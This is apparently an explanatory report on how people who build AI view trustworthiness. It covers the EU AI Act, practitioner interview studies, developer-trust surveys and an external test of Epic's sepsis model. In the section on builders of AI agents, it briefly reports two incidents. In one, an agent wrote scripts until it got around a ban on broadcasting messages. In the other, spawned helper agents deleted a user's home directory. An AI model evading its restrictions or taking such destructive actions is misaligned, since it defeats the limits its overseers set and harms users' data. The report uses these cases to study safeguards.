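The review also looked at whether researchers had checked their claims about trustworthiness, either against objective evidence or under real conditions. The reviewers found no explicit check of either kind in 34 of the 43 papers. The other nine relied mostly on surveys and user studies in controlled settings. Several papers measured people's trust in a system and treated it as evidence that the system deserved trust. Only a handful considered the people who build AI, so the review offers little evidence about whether practitioners use such guidelines. Other researchers have asked practitioners directly.

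### What became law

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its preamble summarises the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines as non-binding principles. The Act turns most of them into duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and AI in products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, give users proper instructions, allow for human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate and secure. Environmental wellbeing remains largely a matter for voluntary codes.

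Article 72 of the Act addresses the weakness that the invented hiring tool exposed. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still complies with the law. The provider must have a written plan for this. Employers who use the software must also monitor it and warn the provider if they find a serious risk. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days.

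The company selling the hiring tool would therefore have to gather some of the evidence in the table's last column. It would not need an outside auditor, because the Act lets providers of hiring software assess their own compliance before they sell it. Authorities can demand the records and investigate afterwards.

These duties were due to apply to hiring software in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A private company's hiring tool that is already on the market on 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, however, have applied since August 2026.

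## What people who build AI told researchers, 2018 to 2026

Practitioners interviewed in 2018 and 2019 wanted to make AI products fairer, but few of their employers gave them time, authority or credit for it. In 2026, people building AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) talked more about whether they could measure an agent's work and stop the agent from doing damage. Both groups described pressure to ship quickly. But they were different people answering different questions, so the contrast is weak evidence that expectations changed.

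### Fairness in product teams, 2018

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 from a wider range of firms. They approached teams whose products had appeared in news stories about bias, wrote to contacts at more than 30 companies, and asked everyone to pass the invitation on. Many people declined because they feared their company would be named in the press. Those who agreed were probably keener on fairness than most of their colleagues.

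The researchers deliberately left "fairness" undefined. They asked interviewees to recall times when their team had discovered a fairness problem, and what they would have asked an all-knowing oracle at that moment. Interviewees most wanted to find such problems before their customers did. Teams searched for security holes in advance, but one software engineer said that a team learns of unfairness only "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 49% of those asked said their team had already found a possible fairness problem in a product. Four in five of the rest suspected they had missed one.

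Academic research at the time mostly offered ways to adjust a model without changing its training data. Product teams usually changed the data first, as the companies in the face analysis audits did. Some changed the product instead. One team's software kept captioning pictures of female doctors as "nurse", so the team replaced both "nurse" and "doctor" with "healthcare professional".

Only 21% of survey respondents said that their team gave fairness a lot of priority, and 36% said that it gave fairness none. Employers seldom rewarded fairness work, and interviewees often did it in their own time. Most teams also had no measure of fairness to track; of the roughly 70 people asked, 23% said that their team had one.

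Some teams could not have calculated such a measure anyway. Companies that make software for American schools are often not allowed to collect pupils' race or sex, so they cannot compare results between groups. One hiring-software team wanted to check its product for bias, so it wrote a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team decided the guesses were too unreliable to use.

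Several interviewees were uneasy about having this responsibility at all. A technical director pointed out that using a model means assuming the future will resemble the past, and asked, "am I in the position to define the future for society or not?"

### Whose job it was, 2019

In late 2019, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the United States, about responsible AI at 19 organisations. They found interviewees through referrals and chose only people whose work touched on responsible AI and directly affected products. These included engineers, product managers, lawyers and human resources staff. They were asked how their organisation divided up the work and rewarded people for it, and what an ideal arrangement would look like.

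Eleven of the 26 were volunteers who did this work on top of their official jobs. One recalled that whenever they raised unfairness or harm, colleagues asked, "Whose job is this?" Some volunteers had investigated biased models that were about to go into use, at some risk to their careers, and their company set up a paid team only after that.

Most organisations acted only when the press or the law forced them to. Some interviewees therefore used the prospect of an outside audit, like the one ProPublica had carried out on COMPAS, as an argument inside their own companies. They asked in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?"

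The main obstacle was how companies measured success. They counted clicks, new customers and revenue, none of which measures prevented harm. Companies also ignored the work in performance reviews, and a few interviewees described it as stressful.

Most interviewees wanted their employers to require a responsible AI review before releasing any new feature. A few organisations already had internal reviews. Some interviewees also wanted outside experts to keep checking products after release. At a workshop Rakova and colleagues held to discuss the results, several groups proposed letting ordinary employees, as well as the board, veto AI projects. Everyone interviewed had some involvement in responsible AI, so we cannot infer from their hopes what an ordinary engineer expected.

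### How practitioners' priorities differed from the public's

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed 175 practitioners, 743 people chosen to match the US population, and 755 online crowdworkers. After excluding inattentive respondents, they had 140 practitioners and 516 members of the public. Each respondent chose the five most important of 12 values. The researchers left "trust" off the list because they thought it too general and too close to transparency and accountability.

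The public chose safety most often (76%), and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. The researchers then described particular systems, such as one that screens loan applications, and asked how much each value mattered in each. Practitioners rated privacy, accountability and transparency about a tenth lower than otherwise similar members of the public did.

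The practitioners may not have been typical. All but 19 answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company. They were also twice as likely as the public to call themselves liberal (52% against 26%), and the researchers estimate that this explains about 27% of the difference between the two groups over fairness. When fairness conflicted with performance, practitioners chose fairness more often than the public did, but after the researchers adjusted for politics and background, that gap could have been due to chance.

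The survey had no questions about who should act on these values or what stopped people from doing so. Respondents could also choose fairness without committing any resources, whereas the product teams of 2018 had to find staff and money for it.

### From principles to products, 2021 to 2024

For *Transformations and Revelations*, Bruijne, Mols and Pridmore (2025) watched developers try to turn principles into software. In 2021 and 2022 they followed an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI in which they were also partners. They sat in on meetings, read project documents and interviewed 22 people, mostly developers and researchers at companies and universities.

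The developers began with a list of 81 requirements on topics such as privacy, security and transparency, much like those in the European guidelines. Nobody expected a product to meet them all. One researcher said that a system could fall short on some and still be accountable or explainable. The developers regularly described trade-offs between requirements, such as between explaining a model's decisions and getting its best performance. Bruijne and colleagues doubt that all these conflicts were real, and suspect that thinking in trade-offs may have made some requirements look harder to combine than they were.

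The law seemed remote to many of the developers. One said that his company had nobody in charge of regulation and did not need an expert, because its research was still far from the market. Project documents did discuss data protection law and the draft AI Act. Rules with concrete instructions and fines changed practice most. An adviser to the project complained that the European requirements had become "just forms we have to fill out".

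The developers also tried to win trust by documenting their choices, producing explanations for different audiences and publishing code that others could run to check whether it worked. They relied on reputation too. One said that EU funding added a layer of trust because companies had to compete for it, though a respected funder's name is only indirect evidence that a system works.

Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, heard something similar from seven practitioners and seven people who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, such as job applicants. The practitioners readily distinguished trust from trustworthiness. Across both groups, interviewees' trust in a system depended more on the other people involved than on the system's features. Few other researchers had asked about trust directly. Pink, Quilty and colleagues, in *Trust, Artificial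 Intelligence and Software Practitioners*, noted that little was known about what engineers who build AI mean by "trust" in their daily work.

Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues asked 34 practitioners which principles of trustworthy AI they had dealt with in their projects (*Trustworthy AI in practice*, 2024). They recruited people through their own contacts, required some knowledge of trustworthy AI, and let each choose between a written survey and an interview with the same questions. Twenty had dealt with privacy, 18 with transparency, 17 with security and only 13 with fairness. The researchers suggest that privacy leads because the law requires it, while the rules on fairness are less clear. This fits the practitioners' own reasons for caring about trustworthy AI, since 27 of them wanted to avoid breaking the law.

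Half of the 34 people said their team had found a problem and left it unfixed. Another 12 said their own team had fixed a problem it found, and five had passed one to a third party. Twelve people gave reasons for not fixing a problem. Seven said the repair would have taken too long, and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse, but none said that nobody knew how to fix it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that teaching engineers more techniques would not have been enough.

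The practitioners ranked a tool for monitoring a model after release as the one that would help them most. They ranked a tool for auditing a finished system among the least useful, perhaps because they thought that was too late to start. But many had little experience of deployed systems. Nineteen said that at most 30% of the AI projects they developed went into real use.

### Builders of AI agents, 2025 and 2026

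*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which covered 306 practitioners and agents already in use. Reliability was the hardest part of the work. Practitioners deliberately limited what agents did on their own, and 68% of the agents took at most 10 steps before a person had to intervene. Some 74% depended mainly on people to judge the results.

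For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, which write, test and repair code. The interviews took place between February and May 2026 and covered how teams build agents and what gets in their way. The interviewees came from 12 organisations, and 15 of the 20 worked for large technology companies, which the researchers favoured because they adopt this technology early. The researchers then asked 80 other builders whether they agreed with the findings, recruiting 55 of them through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants.

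The most common complaint, from 18 of the 20 interviewees, was that they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's work was good. Teams usually run the tests that programmers have already written for the software, but these may be out of date and can fail an agent that has found a better solution. They are also a poor measure of whether other people will be able to maintain the code. An agent can get different scores when it repeats the same test, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the agent is worse. Public benchmarks quickly lose their value because companies train models to do well on them. One interviewee said this took about three months.

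Most teams build agents on another company's model, so an agent can also change when its builders have done nothing. When that company updates the model, the agent may plan its work differently or stop using a tool properly, and earlier test results may no longer apply. Practitioners in 2018 had worried instead about their own data and models.

They also admitted to knowingly taking risks. "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency ..." one said. Another described an agent that was not allowed to broadcast messages but spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a weakness and got around the restriction. In another case, an agent started several thousand helper agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted all the files in a user's home directory.

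Interviewees concluded that written instructions to an agent are not a reliable safeguard. They wanted limits that the agent cannot get around, such as restricted permissions, an isolated environment and a person's approval for risky actions. About 81% of survey respondents rated such limits effective, but nobody tested how often the limits hold.

Agents produce code faster than people can read it, and interviewees complained that whoever generated the code left responsibility for checking it to colleagues later in the process. One regulated organisation automated part of the oversight by pairing each agent in use with a second one that tracked whether people used the first and whether it prevented faults.

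These accounts come mostly from companies with plenty of staff and computing power. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) instead describes start-ups and self-employed developers who build products on language models without dedicated evaluation staff and rely on informal checks and workarounds.

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence in March and April 2026. They found them through their own networks, through referrals and by approaching industries they had missed. Some interviewees were building language models into products, while others used them to write ordinary software. Their organisations faced similar questions about how far to trust the AI and what safeguards to put around it.

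How much proof practitioners needed depended on the product. An architect of driver-assistance systems aimed for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. An engineer at a software services firm compared generative AI to "a genius junior engineer" whose work always needs checking. In one government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policy for it.

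Bosch and colleagues distinguish four ways organisations establish trust. One is containment, which means building the surrounding system so that a mistake by the AI can do little harm. They propose, but have not yet tested, that organisations get into trouble when they give an AI more authority than their checks can support, and waste effort when they give it much less.

### Which expectations lasted

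In nearly all of these studies, practitioners wanted to learn about problems early and to keep looking for them after release. Product teams in 2018 wanted to find unfairness before their customers did. Some of Rakova's interviewees wanted continuous checks on products in use, and the practitioners in Baldassarre's study put monitoring first among the tools they lacked. By 2026, some agent builders were using results from real use to make up for poor tests.

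Fairness is the clearest case of a principle that people name more often than they work on. The practitioners in Jakesch's study chose it more often than the public did, but most respondents to the 2018 survey said their teams did not make it a high priority, and the practitioners in Baldassarre's study had met it least often. Fairness is also missing from the main problems that Lyu and colleagues report, but they wrote up only six of the 23 difficulties they recorded, and a program that repairs code does not sort people into groups as hiring software does. Its absence therefore does not show that agent builders had stopped caring about it.

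Practitioners ask for firm limits on what a system may do, and for protection against a supplier's updates, only in the later studies, most likely because the products changed. A captioning program in 2018 could produce an insulting caption, but it could not delete anyone's files. Practitioners in 2018 might well have demanded the same limits if their software had been able to act on its own.

### Did practitioners change their minds?

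The broadest evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), in which Deng, Balayn and colleagues review 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. They conclude that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, companies have made the work more professional, and toolkits and guidelines are more widely used. They also find that practitioners still lack training, employers' support is uneven, and many tools do not suit people's everyday work.

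The review compares separate groups of people, most of them small. Interview studies, by far the most common kind, averaged 27 participants. About 80% of the papers included Americans, while only nine included anyone from Asia. Researchers also tend to recruit people who already do this work, so some of the growth in awareness may reflect who was recruited. The reviewers were also insiders. Most worked at Microsoft, all had published studies of this kind, and three had co-written the 2018 study of product teams.

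Even so, some of the change is probably real. People may misremember what they believed five years ago, but they can say fairly reliably whether their company has a review process or pays someone to run it. In 2019 many of the people doing this work were volunteers, and later papers describe a more established profession. This is evidence about what companies do, and a company may hire such staff because of a new law even if its engineers think as they did before.

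The evidence that the obstacles have lasted is better. American product managers, European developers and builders of coding agents all mentioned lack of time and fear of worse performance, although the researchers had asked about different things. A quirk of one sample is unlikely to explain that. But nearly all the studies relied on volunteers and personal contacts, so they could share a bias towards people who feel that their employer neglects the subject.

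The words people use are a poor guide to what they expect. Ashley Casovan runs the AI Governance Center at the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. In 2025, Casovan wrote that words like ethics "come and go", while trust had stayed in use. Casovan based this on a mental list rather than empirical analysis, and it concerns people who govern AI, many of whom do not build it.

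None of the studies put the same questions to comparable practitioners several years apart, and Deng and colleagues call for more research that follows practitioners over time. The closest study, *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), builds on Jakesch's survey. It asked people working on AI agents how they reason about ethical dilemmas, which the survey had not covered, so the answers cannot show whether practitioners would still choose fairness as often. Holstein and colleagues published their survey questions in full, so anyone could put them to product teams again.

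## Software developers' trust in AI tools, 2023 to 2026

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked developers every year since 2023 whether they trust AI tools. The share who said they trust them fell to 33% in 2025 and then rose to 87% in 2026. The company changed the question between those two surveys, which probably explains most of the increase. In 2026, nearly half of the developers said they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it. The survey covers developers in general, so it cannot show what people who build AI expect of it.

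### Use rose while stated trust fell

From 2023 to 2025, Stack Overflow asked about accuracy. The 2024 question began "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools", and people could answer that they highly trusted it, somewhat trusted it, neither trusted nor distrusted it, somewhat distrusted it, or highly distrusted it.

| Year | Survey responses | Subject of the question | Trust | Distrust | Already using AI tools |
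|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | almost 90,000 | Accuracy of AI output | 42% | 27% | 44% |
| 2024 | over 65,000 | Accuracy of AI output | 43% | 30% | 62% |
| 2025 | 49,009 | Accuracy of AI output | 33% | 46% | 79% |
| 2026 | 30,903 | AI output in one's own work | 87%, mostly with conditions | 12%, for most tasks | not comparable |

Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) found that only 3% of developers highly trusted AI's accuracy in 2023, and the figure was still 3% two years later. Distrust stood at 27% in 2023, according to Wright's *Developers* (2023), and had risen only slightly by Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024). It rose much more in 2025, when 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", according to Waters's *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*. Such code looks plausible and runs, so the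 mistake may take a while to find. People who use the tools every day will encounter more of these mistakes, which is one way trust can fall as use rises.

The fall in trust in 2025 may be smaller than it looks, because Stack Overflow may have asked a different group of people than in 2024. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question. About 37,600 (61.8% of 60,907) said they already used AI, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only them. In 2025, 16% of respondents neither used AI nor planned to. If they also answered the trust question, and all of them distrusted AI, then 39% of the remaining respondents would have trusted it and 36% would have distrusted it. Trust would then have fallen by about 4 percentage points rather than 10.

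The survey's results on whether people like AI tools give some support to this explanation. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6.4% in 2024 to 20.4% in 2025. The number of answers in 2024 suggests that this question, too, had gone only to people who used AI or planned to.

Stack Overflow has also given three different figures for trust in 2025. The 33% figure combines respondents who highly trusted AI's accuracy with those who somewhat trusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) instead reports a fall from 40% to 29%. Those figures may count only the respondents who answered "somewhat trust", since their share was roughly the same, at 40.3% in 2024 and about 30% in 2025. The 2026 survey site puts the 2025 figure at 31%, which might refer to professional developers.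 The share of professionals who trusted AI was 1.4 points lower than the share of all respondents in 2024, and a similar gap in 2025 would put it at 31% or 32%. Both explanations are guesses. The 33% figure is the safest to use because it comes with a matching figure for distrust.

### The new question in 2026

In 2026 the question began "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" and no longer included the word "accuracy". The answer options also changed. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports responses from 14,304 people.

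| Answer | Share |
|---|---:|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

To get 87%, the company added up the four answers that begin "I trust it":

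48.0 + 16.3 + 16.3 + 6.6 = 87.2.

The sum is correct, and everyone counted in it does have what the company calls "some level of trust". But the company could just as accurately have announced that 23% of developers trust AI for many tasks, or that 7% trust it with important decisions.

The survey site also misdescribes the largest group by reporting that 48% trust AI only for low-risk tasks that are easy to verify. Low risk was a separate answer, so someone among the 48% might let AI write part of a payment system if good tests would catch a mistake. Since people could pick only one answer, the 48% may also leave out developers who verify everything but chose the low-risk answer because they also keep AI away from risky work.

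### Why the two years cannot be subtracted

A developer who tests every answer from an AI tool because she finds one in five is wrong might well have said in 2025, when asked about the tool's accuracy, that she somewhat distrusted it. In 2026 she would probably choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". That answer would move her from the distrustful group to the trusting one, although neither she nor the tool had changed.

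Enough people like her could account for the whole jump. Of every 100 people who answered in 2025, 33 trusted AI's accuracy, 46 distrusted it and about 21 did neither. The 2026 question had no neutral answer. If everyone who trusted AI or did neither chose one of the four trusting answers, that would make about 54. The total would reach 87 if about 33 of the 46 distrustful people also chose one.

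Some developers probably did come to trust AI more, since the tools improved a great deal during the year. But it would be odd for trust to have nearly tripled when developers' general opinion of AI tools hardly changed. Between 2025 and 2026, the share with a favourable view rose from 60% to 62%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 20.4% to 21.5%.

The respondents had also changed. The 2026 survey had 37% fewer responses than the 2025 survey. Fewer than half of the respondents answered the trust question, and hardly any of them were non-users of AI tools. The share of respondents who work alone rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year, which may reflect a real shift in the industry or a different mix of people taking part. Looking only at professionals would not help, because any such group would have to be defined differently in 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software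 developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the survey no longer asked people whether they were developers by profession. The question about using AI also changed, so the table has no comparable figure for 2026.

### Who answers, and what the company gains

Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead may never see the invitation. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited the site less for simple questions, and the number of survey responses has fallen by about two-thirds since 2023. If keen users of AI are leaving faster than sceptics, the survey will understate trust a little more each year. This could explain part of the fall in reported trust up to 2025, but not the rise in 2026.

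The large samples do not solve this problem. If the 14,304 people had been a random sample of developers, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. That margin does not include the error from leaving out developers who never saw the survey.

Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject. It licenses its archive of human-written answers to AI companies and advertises this service as a way to "boost AI performance and trust". When it announced the 2025 results, it described an emerging role for itself as the "human-verified source of truth for AI-generated code". Low trust in AI helps it promote that role. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive said that only about 30% of developers trusted AI's output, and argued that AI tools are only as valuable as the information they work from.

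A figure of 87% serves this purpose less well, but the company also stressed in its 2026 announcement that 93% of respondents want AI to cite its sources. That total includes 14% who called citations only "somewhat important". None of this suggests that anyone altered the answers, and the company publishes enough detail for outsiders to check its headlines. The company's interest is more likely to affect which questions it asks and which totals it announces.

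### What Google's surveys found

DORA, Google's research programme on how teams build and release software, asked developers how much they had trusted the quality of AI-generated code over the previous three months, according to its *Survey Questions*. The five answers ran from "not at all" to "a great deal", with no option for active distrust. The 2024 figures below come from DORA (2024) and DeBellis and Storer's *DORA Report Preview* (2024). The 2025 figures come from a Google director quoted in Global Finance's *Developers On AI*. The share answering "somewhat" is what remains after subtracting the other answers.

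| Trust in AI-generated code | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A lot or a great deal | 24% | 24% |
| Somewhat | 37% | 46% |
| A little | 27% | 23% |
| Not at all | 12% | 7% |

On this measure, trust rose slightly in the same year that Stack Overflow's figure dropped. The share of developers with a lot of trust stayed the same, but fewer had little or none. Some of the rise may come from people who had just started using AI, since the share using it grew from 76% to 90%.

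The share of respondents who trusted AI-generated output at least "somewhat" rose from 61% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. TechTarget (2025) gave the opposite impression by comparing the 70% with a 2024 figure of 87.9%, which also included people who trusted it only "a little".

DORA's 2024 result also suggests how much the wording matters. That year, 88% of its respondents had at least a little trust in AI-generated code, while 43% of Stack Overflow's respondents trusted AI's accuracy. The two surveys reached different people, but a 45-point gap in the same year makes a 54-point jump after a change of question much less surprising.

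Google, by contrast, benefits from confidence in AI because it sells AI coding tools. *Fostering developers' trust in generative artificial intelligence* (Storer, DeBellis and colleagues, 2024) called the low levels of trust "concerning", since distrustful developers might miss out on productivity gains. Google found a slight rise in trust, while the company that benefits from doubts about AI found a decline.

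A smaller survey supports Stack Overflow's figure for 2025, but not the fall in trust. The Solidity project, which maintains a programming language for blockchain software, surveyed 1,095 developers that year and found that 45% distrusted AI's output, though most of them used it anyway.

The popular claim that developers trusted AI less the more they used it therefore rests mainly on one survey. Both series support the weaker claim that use grew faster than trust between 2024 and 2025. DORA's trust figures stop in 2025, so they cannot be used to check Stack Overflow's result for 2026.

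### Trust that depends on checking

In the most popular answer in 2026, developers said they would rely on AI only if they could check its output. Philosophers who think that people trust a program only once they stop checking it would not call this trust. If trust means willingness to rely on something, the 48% who gave this answer do trust AI, but only under a condition that depends as much on their own work as on the tool.

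A hypothetical task shows why the condition makes sense. A developer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code by hand. An AI tool writes it almost instantly and gets it right 80% of the time, and when it fails she writes the code herself. If she can check the result in 10 minutes by running tests, the job takes her 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes on average. If she has to spend 50 minutes reading unfamiliar code to check it, the average is 62 minutes, and she would do better without the tool. The tool is equally accurate in both cases. (The example assumes that her check catches every mistake, which real tests do not.)

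Google's research fits this account. Storer and colleagues report that developers trusted AI more when they thought their organisation's code review and automated testing were rigorous. They also trusted it more in their preferred programming language, probably because they could better judge the result. One developer told DORA's interviewers that companies were not worried about people pasting in AI-generated code, because they had "so many layers to check it". These associations do not prove that better testing causes trust, but how developers use AI is consistent with that explanation. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where a mistake can reach customers at once.

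These developers are therefore partly trusting their tests and their colleagues. An employer could raise its developers' stated trust in AI by improving its tests, without changing the model.

The condition is also becoming harder to meet. The people who build coding agents had complained that agents produce code faster than anyone can read it. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reported that in August 2026 developers still used manual checks to decide what went into live products. Three months later, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) described a study which found that verification "has not kept pace" with the spread of such code. Stack Overflow's question does not measure how much developers check, because someone who trusts only what she can verify may still approve code unread when a deadline is close. Measuring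 that would require records of how often developers test or read AI-generated code before they release it, and how many faults they miss.

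## A hospital's sepsis warning system checked after release

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent test. The model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Epic's replacement model is considerably better, but most of its alerts are also false.

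### What Epic sold and what it reported

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and the risk of death rises by about 4% with each hour's delay. But the early symptoms are vague, and many patients with an ordinary infection have them too.

The Epic Sepsis Model calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes from each patient's electronic record. It used age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medicines, including antibiotics. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each piece of information a weight and turns the weighted sum into an estimate of risk. Epic had set the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

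Epic's documents for customers reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Northpointe had used the same measure in its 2009 study of COMPAS. Epic (2019) also advertised in *Reducing Sepsis Mortality by One-Fifth with Epic* that Lee Health, a customer in Florida, had cut sepsis mortality by 20% since 2015. Lee Health had introduced a treatment checklist along with the alerts, so the drop does not show how much the model contributed.

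Epic's AUC depended on how the company had identified sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that such a model learns to predict the cases clinicians recognise, at the moment they recognise them, although "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". Franglen's admissions program had the same limitation because he built it to match the panel's decisions.

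### The Michigan study

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, was an Epic customer, so the researchers had both the scores and the patients' full records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a case as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and the patient had two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. They used only scores from before the patient met this definition, and treated a score of 6 or more as an alert.

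The AUC was 0.63. The counts below follow from the published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was therefore 33%. The specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, was 83%. With a base rate of about 7%, the positive predictive value is

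(0.33 × 0.07) ÷ (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) = 0.023 ÷ 0.181 = 0.127, or about 13%.

The counts give 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%, because the actual base rate was 6.6%. The false positive rate would have had to fall from 17% to about 2.5% for half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity.

If staff had checked each patient only once, at the first alert, they would have checked about eight patients for every case of sepsis. (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the figure as 15, which does not fit the study's counts.) If they had checked every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

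Doctors were already treating many of the patients the model caught. Only 183 patients with sepsis had an alert and had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. About 40% of the 1,709 cases without an alert also went without timely antibiotics, so the model flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 cases treated late. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the researchers as writing that the model found "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". This understates the model's share, because 183 is 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

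### Does Epic's reply hold up?

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's response that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration". In Epic's view, they had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first and picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

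But Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, and Epic recommended a setting between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases at 6 and would have missed more. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which compares patients' scores directly without using a threshold. The weights in this version were fixed, so a hospital could choose who received alerts and at what score, but could not change how the model ranked patients.

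Another study tried higher thresholds. EHRIntelligence reported that with the threshold between 8 and 10, the model could have identified only 13% to 20% of patients far enough ahead of clinicians to be useful. Clinicians had typically acted on a suspicion of infection one to two and a half hours before the score reached that range.

Epic's best argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". Even counting only one alert per patient, there were 38 alerts for each of those 183. If a nurse needs five minutes to respond to an alert, that is about three hours of work for each patient identified this way, which a hospital might gladly accept. But nurses may stop taking alerts seriously when 37 out of 38 make no difference.

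### How doctors' suspicions get into the score

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the patient's record, and the model's score rises at 12:15. At 1:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who compares the score with the time of onset will credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

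*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came about this way. The study examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

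| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order for a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of patients who had an alert before clinicians acted went on to have sepsis, roughly the same share as among all patients. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the data the model uses "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

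The AUC of 0.47 probably makes Epic's model look somewhat worse than it was. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. The cut-off often came within hours for patients with sepsis, while patients who never had sepsis or an order for it could be scored for days, which gave them more chances of a high score. The researchers also built a simple model that used no doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference between the two drops is better evidence than the 0.47 alone that Epic's model depended on what doctors had already done.

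These results also clarify which scores the 2021 study excluded. The university's announcement said the researchers had removed scores recorded after a clinician intervened. Kamran and colleagues describe the cut-off as the onset of sepsis, and the AUC of 0.63 fits their account.

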